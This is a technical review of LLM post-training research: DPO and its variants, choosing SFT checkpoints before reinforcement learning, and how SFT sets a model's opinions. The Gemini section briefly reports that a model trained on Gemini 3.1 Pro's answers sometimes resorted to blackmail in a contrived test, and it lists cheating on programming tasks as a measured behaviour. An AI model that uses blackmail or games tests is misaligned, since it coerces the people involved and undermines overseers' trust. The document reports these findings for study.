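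Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, compared OPA-DPO with other methods on a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model. On MMBench, a test with checkable answers, OPA-DPO scored 87.2%, against 84.9% for plain DPO and 86.2% for SFT alone. OPA-DPO requires corrected answers and another supervised run, which can leave the model more peaked if it goes on too long. It also doesn't fix the ranking problem. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on chosen answers hardly raised ranking accuracy, which makes sense because the model never learns which answers are worse.

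Ren and Sutherland also propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answer likely enough that pushing it down has a useful effect. If extra SFT changed the peaked distribution above to 0.60, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.15, B would lose 18% of its probability from the same push against D, instead of 30%. However, SFT also teaches the model to give answers that DPO must then remove. The risk may be small if the rejected answers only have poor style or minor errors, but if they contain dangerous instructions, a failed or shortened DPO run could leave the model worse than before.

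Zhang and colleagues also use rejected answers during SFT, at a low weight, to keep the model from becoming overconfident. They say this should preserve some probability for those answers, but their printed formula penalises the model for giving them too much. During DPO, they reduce the push against any rejected answer whose average log-probability per token is already low, and they credit this change with most of the improvement. The full method reached 89.6% on MMBench.

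Choosing more distinct pairs deals with displacement directly. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Scoring the pairs takes only one pass through the model, but a developer who paid for the comparisons would discard most of them.

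### Adding an SFT term or using the model's own answers

A developer can also keep training on the chosen answer during DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)$$

The added SFT term penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability, whatever happens to the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues tried λ at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval result. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.8 points, the raw win rate stayed the same, and the share of correctly ranked pairs rose by 0.4 points. At λ = 0.5, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which implies that their code averages the term over tokens. Code that sums over tokens would need a much smaller λ.

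In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop, though filtering the pairs raised refusals further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline in chosen answers' probabilities with such a term, but it had no run without the term for comparison. The term adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates the chosen answer's probability. However, it pulls the policy towards one particular wording, which may be worse than what the policy could write itself.

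Stopping the decline in the chosen answers' probability doesn't necessarily improve the model's answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests SquaredPO, a loss that measures distance from the reference model differently from DPO. Chosen answers lost much less probability under SquaredPO than under DPO, and the difference grew over training. On benchmarks, however, SquaredPO was slightly better than DPO at coding, worse at science and mathematics, and about the same on the rest. This fits the view of Razin and colleagues that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following.

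On-policy pairs avoid the worst squeezing because the policy itself generates the rejected answers. In the four-token example, lowering the probability of the most likely token, A, raises the probability of all the others. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes a similar contrast in vision-language models. After training on off-policy pairs, the tokens that produce a false image description could remain the most likely, whereas on-policy pairs suppressed them directly.

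To keep the pairs on-policy, the model has to generate new answers repeatedly, and a person or an automated judge has to assess them. The answers also tend to be similar, particularly after SFT has reduced their variety. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, refusal rates collapsed after training on pairs that the model had just generated. On-policy data therefore needs a check that the two answers in each pair differ in the quality that matters.

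### Training without a reference model

SimPO removes the reference model from the loss and averages log-probabilities over tokens. With $|y|$ for an answer's length, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a target for how far the chosen answer should be ahead. Take a chosen answer of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −80 and a rejected one of 50 tokens with −45. The shorter answer is more likely overall, but the chosen one does better per token, at −0.8 against −0.9. With β = 2 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, its lead of 0.1 contributes 0.2, short of the target, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.57. The weight falls below 0.5 only once the lead exceeds 0.25 per token.

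An SFT model that favours the rejected answer can no longer reduce a pair's weight in this way, and training no longer needs memory for a second model. The SFT model still matters as the starting point. Both answers can still become less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. SimPO also has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, and it adds another setting to tune.

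In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 3 to 6 points higher than DPO's in all four main settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, got mixed results on GSM8K, which measures correctness by exact match. Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on pairs made from the models' own attempts at the training problems.

| Model size | Before training | More SFT | DPO | SimPO |
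|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, Li also compared DPO with 19 variants, using five runs each. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. SimPO's settings may explain part of that gap. Li lists a β of 0.1, while Yuan and colleagues followed SimPO's developers and tried 2 and 10. If SimPO also ran at 0.1, its target of 0.5 would have required a lead of 5 per token, which hardly any pair could reach. The ranking reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO was also particularly good at following the required answer format. On the harder MATH benchmark, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. These results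 give little reason to expect a new loss to help on every task.

### What pushing answers down contributes

Squeezing and displacement might suggest weakening the push against rejected answers as much as possible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that effects seen in a single update are a poor guide to a whole training run. They measured the pull on chosen answers and the push against rejected ones separately:

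1. They trained a model with DPO and had the final version answer a set of new prompts.
2. They went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated how a small update would change the probability of those final answers.
3. They split each update into the part that raises chosen answers and the part that lowers rejected ones, to see which part was moving the model towards its eventual behaviour.

They did this for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, training both on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the pull on chosen answers moved the models towards their final answers early in training, while the push against rejected answers moved them away. Later the two swapped roles. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, which the team tested with Pythia, the pull on chosen answers accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers throughout training.

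Moving towards the final answers may not improve the model, since the final model may be poor. The team therefore tried removing the push against rejected answers early in training, when it opposed movement towards the final answers, and separately removing the pull on chosen answers late in training. The win rate fell in both cases. They conclude that each part usefully restrains the other, much as regularisation keeps a model from overfitting. In PPO and GRPO, the push against low-scoring answers offset the pull towards high-scoring ones throughout training, which they think helps the policy keep exploring.

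Wang and colleagues then tried a version of DPO that starts by only raising the probability of chosen answers and gradually shifts to lowering the probability of rejected ones. Its average win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than ordinary DPO's for both models and for Llama-3-8B, over three runs each. Developers who use it have to choose when the shift begins and ends, and the team chose its settings using held-out data.

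## Why the best supervised checkpoint can be the wrong starting point

The SFT checkpoint with the best benchmark score often doesn't produce the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, and several later experiments found the same. Developers usually save several checkpoints during SFT and start the second stage from the one that scores highest, which makes sense if that checkpoint also leads to the best model after further training. Kang and colleagues point out that separate teams often run the two stages, each trying to maximise its own scores.

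In an invented example, model A always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the other half, so it scores 50%. Model B solves each problem 40% of the time, so it scores 40%. During reinforcement learning, each model writes 16 answers to every problem. Model A's answers to any one problem are all right or all wrong, so none scores above the average for that problem and the model learns nothing. Model B nearly always gives both right and wrong answers, so training can improve it on every problem.

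### Testing the assumption on mathematics

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the SFT examples and the number of passes over them (epochs), then trained each model with GRPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem.

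With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. Higher SFT scores therefore tended to go with higher final scores on average, but they were a poor guide to choosing between two particular checkpoints. With Qwen3-4B, the two scores appeared unrelated. SFT raised that model's score substantially, but after reinforcement learning most versions scored about the same or lower.

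Repeating examples could raise the SFT score without improving the final model. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, but its final score stopped improving after two. Qwen3-4B's final score fell as SFT went on. Some repetition still helped. For the same SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

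Short worked solutions had a similar effect. The model learns them quickly because they resemble what it already writes, and training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection. But the final scores were significantly lower, probably because a model learns less about long reasoning from short solutions. Some popular methods for selecting SFT data may have the same weakness, because they favour examples that are natural or easy for the model. Qwen3-4B's best final result came after SFT on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest examples.

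### Held-out loss and pass@k as predictors

Kang and colleagues found two measurements that predicted the final score better. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on worked solutions that the model hasn't trained on. Over repeated epochs, this loss eventually rose steeply while benchmark accuracy was still improving, and models with higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

Accuracy and loss can both rise because accuracy depends only on whether the model's own answers are right, while the loss depends on the probability the model gives to every token in a reference solution. Suppose training shifts so much probability to the model's usual next token that a valid alternative falls from 5% to 0.01%. Accuracy hardly changes, but where the reference solution uses the alternative, the loss on that token rises from 3.0 to 9.2. Reinforcement learning is then much less likely to sample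 the alternative.

The other predictor is pass@k with a large k. To estimate it, the researchers sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 4 answers out of 256 are correct, pass@1 is 1.6%, but pass@64 is 69%. A large k therefore raises the score on problems that the model solves occasionally, where reinforcement learning can improve the model most.

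The table shows how much of the variation in final scores each measurement predicted. The figures differ from the 43% above because Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the SFT models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest.

| What varied during SFT | Model | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
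| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

SFT accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with the checkpoints' final ranking, compared with 0.90 or more for the other two measurements. But each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, and the uncertainty in the second row is large. The final scores are also the best from several runs and checkpoints, so they show what a starting model can reach more than what a typical run achieves.

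Developers can't use held-out loss to compare models trained on different datasets, because a model trained on long solutions gives other long solutions a higher probability, whether or not it reasons better. Pass@64 avoids this issue but requires at least 64 answers to every test problem, which takes a lot of computation when answers are long. Kang and colleagues suggest using the loss to discard weak checkpoints and pass@k to rank the rest. A developer who wants to predict the final score can run reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints and fit a line to the results. With three runs on Llama-3-8B, combining loss and pass@k explained 86% of the variation among the remaining models, compared with 48% for SFT accuracy.

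### Changing the SFT loss

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar test that varied the SFT loss itself. The team trained Qwen3 models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. Across 19 checkpoints, the ranking often changed after reinforcement learning. The table shows some results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

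| SFT loss | Pass@1 before | Pass@128 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 22.5% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary SFT with a weak KL penalty | 10.0% | – | 42.8% |
| Ordinary SFT with a strong KL penalty | 5.0% | – | 8.8% |
| TopLogP: only tokens the model already finds likely | 20.0% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| TopP: the same tokens, with a gentler loss | 13.8% | 56.3% | 18.8% |

Before reinforcement learning, TopLogP scored twice as high as SFT with a weak KL penalty, but afterwards it scored less than a quarter as high. The team calls TopLogP the best choice before reinforcement learning and the worst after it. The detailed results don't quite support this, because ordinary SFT scored higher before and SFT with a strong KL penalty scored lower after.

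The ranking also changed with model size. On the 4-billion-parameter model, TopLogP rose from 33.8% to 58.8%. TopP and ordinary SFT both finished at 42.5%, though TopP started at 37.5% and ordinary SFT at 10.0%. Most scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a sampling error of around 5 points. The larger reversals are too big to be noise, but the small differences could be.

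These results also qualify the case for pass@k. Among the seven losses with a pass@128 score, leaving aside the team's own method, ordinary SFT had the lowest pass@128 and the highest final score. Pass@k may therefore work for comparing checkpoints trained with the same loss but fail when the losses differ. The figures call for caution, though, because the table lists a lower pass@128 than pass@1 for ordinary SFT, which is impossible on the same problems. Either the two columns come from different test conditions or one of them contains an error.

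### PEAR: weighting tokens by what follows them

The team's explanation for the reversals is that SFT trains a model on solutions written by another model, here Qwen3-8B, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own solutions. A demonstration may begin with a step that works only because a stronger model can complete the argument. A weaker model that copies that step may be unable to finish.

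Their method, PEAR, gives such steps less weight during SFT. It works as follows:

1. For each token in a demonstration, compute the probability that the model in training gives it, divided by the probability that the demonstration's author gave it.
2. Multiply these ratios over all the tokens that come later in the answer. The product shows how plausible the rest of the demonstration is for the model in training, relative to its author.
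3. Multiply the token's ordinary SFT loss by this product.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_\beta$ for the author, the weight of token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

where $\gamma$, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. Statisticians call such ratios importance weights. They make an average over one distribution's samples stand in for an average over another's: a continuation that the model would write half as often as the author counts half as much.

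Suppose an answer has three tokens, A, B and C. After A, the author gives B a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.1. After B, the author gives C 0.8 and the model gives it 0.2. The ratios are 0.11 for B and 0.25 for C. If we ignore $\gamma$, A gets a weight of 0.11 × 0.25, or about 0.03. B gets 0.25, and C gets 1 because nothing follows it. The model therefore learns very little about starting with A, because it would rarely continue as the author did.

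In a long answer, a product of raw ratios could become very large or shrink almost to zero, so PEAR limits each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35. With these limits, A's weight in the example would be 0.85. Fifty unlikely tokens in a row would still reduce the weight to about 0.02. Another version gives every token in a short block the same weight. On the puzzles, blocks of eight tokens gave a final score of 68.8%, compared with 45.0% for a separate weight for each token.

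Using only the token's own ratio and ignoring later tokens usually did worse than ordinary SFT. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 30% on mathematics with this simpler method, compared with 36% with ordinary SFT and 41% with PEAR.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, PEAR raised average final accuracy by 4 to 6 points on three of four models. On the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already distilled from DeepSeek R1, accuracy rose by 25 points, from 14% to 39%. That model's pass@8 on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 5% to 35%, while Qwen3-8B scored 35% on the same measure with either method. The distilled model's baseline was very weak, however, as ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning left it at only 1% on both AIME tests.

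PEAR also helped when SFT and reinforcement learning used different collections of puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B finished at 38.3% after PEAR, 13.1% after ordinary SFT and 2.8% without any SFT. But PEAR wasn't better in every version. In the detailed puzzle results for that model, one of the two PEAR runs rose from 20.0% to 45.0%, while the other fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, below ordinary SFT.

PEAR requires the probability that the model that generated the demonstrations assigned to each token. Developers who buy data or use a closed model may not have these probabilities, but in the team's tests, probabilities from a related open model worked nearly as well. Human-written demonstrations are harder to handle because no model produced them.

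### Taking the weights from the original model

PEAR is one of a group of methods designed specifically to prepare models for reinforcement learning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off that many of these methods address. Giving some tokens much more weight can improve imitation but leave the model with too little variety to explore.

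*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with DFT, an existing method that weights each token by its current probability under the model being trained. Tokens that already have a high probability get larger updates and become likelier still, which increases their weight again, while unlikely tokens drop out of training. PriFT instead computes the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT. This prevents the feedback loop and adds about 17% to the compute needed for a two-epoch run.

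One version, PriFT-prob, weights each token by the probability the frozen model gives it. The other, PriFT-mass, adds up the probabilities of that token and all the tokens that are no likelier, then gives the token full weight if the total is at least 0.5 and leaves it out otherwise. If the frozen model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training uses the example's token only if it is one of the first two.

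The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

| SFT method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

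DFT was 13 points ahead of ordinary SFT before later training and 3 points behind after it. Pass@16 didn't predict this change, since DFT was slightly ahead on that too, though 16 is a modest number of attempts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DFT kept its lead over ordinary SFT, at 35.2% against 32.2%. PriFT-mass had the highest accuracy before and after later training on both models, so a high SFT score doesn't itself harm later training, and the result depends on how SFT achieved that score.

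### Skills that peak early

A checkpoint can also lose skills that the benchmark doesn't test. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. With a 1, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 under the test rule.

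Llama-3.2-11B had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept improving for hundreds more checkpoints. Loss on held-out problems that used the training rule also fell, so it would not have revealed the decline under the new rule.

Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost skill, but only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. In that range, the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of problems under the training rule, so reinforcement learning had both successes and failures to learn from. Jin and colleagues think reinforcement learning helped because many hands have several solutions. SFT lowers the probability of any solution missing from the data, while reinforcement learning uses a program that checks the arithmetic and rewards every correct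 solution.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and GRPO. The table shows four of the 16 checkpoints.

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule: before → after | New rule: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% → 20.6% | 19.7% → 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% → 47.7% | 14.1% → 19.7% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% → 60.3% | 17.5% → 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% → 73.1% | 12.8% → 9.8% |

Starting from checkpoint 1,600 gives the best final model if only the training rule matters, but checkpoint 800 is the better start if the new rule matters too. The test had 234 problems, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Even the best recovery only matched the level that SFT had reached at checkpoint 100.

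Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on general reasoning examples, then with reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics problems. Its average on six other benchmarks, covering areas such as science, safety and truthfulness, fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. The model scored highest before any SFT, so this result doesn't show an early peak. Skipping SFT didn't protect the other skills, as the safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 after 400 steps of reinforcement learning alone.

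Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions and their strengths to look for a cause. SFT hardly changed the strengths but rotated the directions, and undoing part of the rotation restored some of Llama's lost skill. A version of SFT that blocked updates along the strongest directions kept more accuracy under the new rule, scoring 11.5% at checkpoint 800 compared with 6.0% for ordinary SFT, without losing accuracy under the training rule. They call this method preliminary.

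### Checkpoints that made training collapse

Starting from the wrong checkpoint can make the second stage fail completely. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while reasoning. They ran SFT on solutions from a larger model, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training worked from epoch 8 but eventually collapsed from epochs 1 and 16.

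At epoch 1, the model called the tool often but used it badly, repeating checks and looping. The reward depended only on the final answer, and reinforcement learning amplified these habits. Epoch 16 was harder to recognise as a bad choice because it had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8. Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two give slightly different probabilities to the same text, and this difference was about five times larger at epoch 16 than at epoch 8. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger difference to the model starting to copy irrelevant features of its teacher, which made it more likely to produce very improbable tokens.

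They recommend choosing the checkpoint by pass@k, which indicates whether the model has learned to use the tool well, and by answer length, because growing length can be a sign that the model is copying its teacher's long-windedness. Even from a good checkpoint, training collapsed when they made four updates from each batch of answers. It became stable when they generated fresh answers for every update. They tested only three starting points on one model, so their results don't establish how wide the safe range is.

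### When more SFT helped DPO

Li, Yu and Wang (2026) found in *From SFT to RL* that longer SFT made the preference stage more successful. They trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code, and counted a result as correct only if the model identified the flaw in the original code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it. DPO scored 34.9% higher after five epochs of SFT than after one. This is a relative gain, so a score of 20% would have become about 27%. ORPO, which combines an SFT loss with a preference loss and needs no reference model, gained 14.5%.

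Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT makes the chosen answers lose more probability during DPO, which might have suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the improvement is that Li and colleagues built the DPO pairs by sampling eight answers per prompt from the SFT model and having another language model mark them right or wrong. A prompt yields a pair only if it has at least one right answer and one wrong one. On a difficult task, a stronger SFT model produces a correct answer for more prompts, which gives DPO more to learn from, and DPO doesn't have to discover new answers during training. GRPO does depend on exploration, and Li and colleagues report that too much SFT limited its gains, although it still gave the best results overall.

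The best amount of SFT therefore depends on the second stage. The experiments stopped at five epochs, so longer SFT might worsen DPO's results too.

### What may differ with human preferences

None of these experiments used human judgements as the reward. Most used programs that check answers to mathematics problems or puzzles. The security experiments came closest to preference training, but their judging model compared each answer with a known flaw, so the reward measured correctness rather than taste.

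RLHF also usually has a stronger KL penalty than the experiments by Kang and colleagues, which used none, or the PEAR experiments, which used a weight of only 0.01. A strong penalty should make checkpoints less likely to change rank, so the SFT score might predict the final score better. But it also makes a poor start harder to correct, so choosing the wrong checkpoint could do more harm.

Pass@k has no direct equivalent when there is no correct answer. A developer could sample 64 answers and take the highest score from a reward model, but the more answers they sample, the more likely the top score is to be one of the reward model's mistakes. Asking people to judge 64 answers to every prompt would be slow and expensive. Held-out loss is easier to use here because it requires only example answers, but none of these experiments tested whether it predicts how much people will like the final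 model.

A model that always gives much the same answer is probably a risky starting point for training against a reward model too, since that training also needs answers with different scores.

Comparing checkpoints fairly is also harder in RLHF, because a reward model trained on one checkpoint's answers may score another's less accurately. A team that tests several checkpoints with the same reward model could end up choosing the one whose answers the reward model scores most accurately. To avoid this, the team would have to collect comparisons of answers from every candidate.

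## Values and errors from supervised training that preference training leaves in place

SFT can give a model opinions and habits that its developers never chose, and preference training often leaves them in place. The second stage changes only behaviour that affects which answer is preferred or how much reward it gets. If the preferred and rejected answers take the same view of immigration, or if a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know", the second stage doesn't train the model out of what it learned in the first.

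### How SFT sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed through both stages. They used 550 questions that call for a value judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They chose the questions from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each saved checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement.

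Averaging over a topic's questions gives $v_t(s)$, the probability that the model takes stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$. Drift magnitude is the change in this probability over a training stage:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If the probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and enters the confidence interval of its peak after 200 of 2,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.10.

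The team ran SFT on Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The team saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 steps, so that drift time probably corresponds to the first checkpoint, and the shift may have happened sooner. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

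These differences match the training data. Among the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72% were neutral. In a sample of those neutral conversations, 62% were refusals to take a position and the rest were balanced discussions. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples supported the topic. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a side effect.

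### How much preference training changed them

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO, which has no reference model. They used two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift". Their own results for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut:

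| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

PPO's effect on the model's views on abortion can fairly be called "minimal", but SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 percentage points. On immigration, SimPO raised support by more than SFT on Alpaca had, and Bhatia and colleagues treat the Alpaca increase as evidence that SFT sets a model's values. Drift times in this stage were low, mostly between 0.14 and 0.42, but this shows only that the changes came early.

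The neutral share fell in all nine cases. The plots for this stage show a model trained on WildChat, so one possible reason is that SFT had taught it to refuse and the preference data favoured answers that engage with the question. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this. SFT still produced the largest single change, but preference training can noticeably shift opinions even with data not designed to do so.

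### The value gap in preference data

To explain why preference training didn't change the model's values more, the team measured the value gap, which is the distance between the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. If the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for one answer and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the other, the gap is 0.14. It can exceed 1.2 when one answer is strongly supportive and the other strongly opposed. Most related pairs in both datasets had a very small gap and differed mainly in tone, length or style. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the internal features of a small Gemma model. When the model trained on UltraFeedback, preference optimisation lowered the loss mostly by strengthening features for style and presentation, and less by strengthening features for concepts such as honesty.

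Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset with a wide gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They took prompts on the 11 topics from the two standard datasets and had another model write one answer in favour and one against, which gave 9,453 pairs. In one version the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat.

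| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, the wide gap overrode the opinions from SFT. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, almost a complete reversal, although Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance that SFT made unlikely. SimPO increased support but hardly increased opposition, and PPO barely changed either.

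The value gap can't be the whole explanation, because PPO raised support for climate action by only 0.05 on these pairs, compared with 0.20 on UltraFeedback. The team attributes PPO's stability to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of the difference. PPO doesn't always preserve opinions. In a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO training that favoured answers opposing climate action raised opposition by 0.42, compared with 0.11 for DPO. The Llama figures need checking, because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for a Qwen model.

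### Safety behaviour in Gemini

Much larger models show a similar pattern. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through every training stage, with versions given only SFT after pre-training. The two versions of each model scored much the same on tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas. The team doesn't extend the finding to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Reinforcement learning could still influence safety through the SFT data, because a model that has been through that stage may write the answers that the next model learns to imitate.

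Such a trait is hard to remove from the SFT data. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own data or from two other models.

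The team next looked at the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the model's confusion about dates, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with answers from the Olmo data removed it. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. It thinks the model learns each trait from the remaining Gemini answers when the obvious examples are missing, but doesn't know which features of those answers are responsible.

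### How SFT can teach a model to guess

SFT examples often contain facts that the base model didn't learn in pretraining. Suppose an example pairs a question about an obscure painter's birth year with the answer "1874". The model can't work out the year, but it can lower its loss by spreading probability over plausible years and giving almost none to "I don't know", which never appears as an answer. After training on many such examples, it answers unfamiliar questions with a confident guess.

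Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this guess as the single distribution of answers that would do best on all the unfamiliar examples $D_{\text{unf}}$ if the model ignored the questions:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

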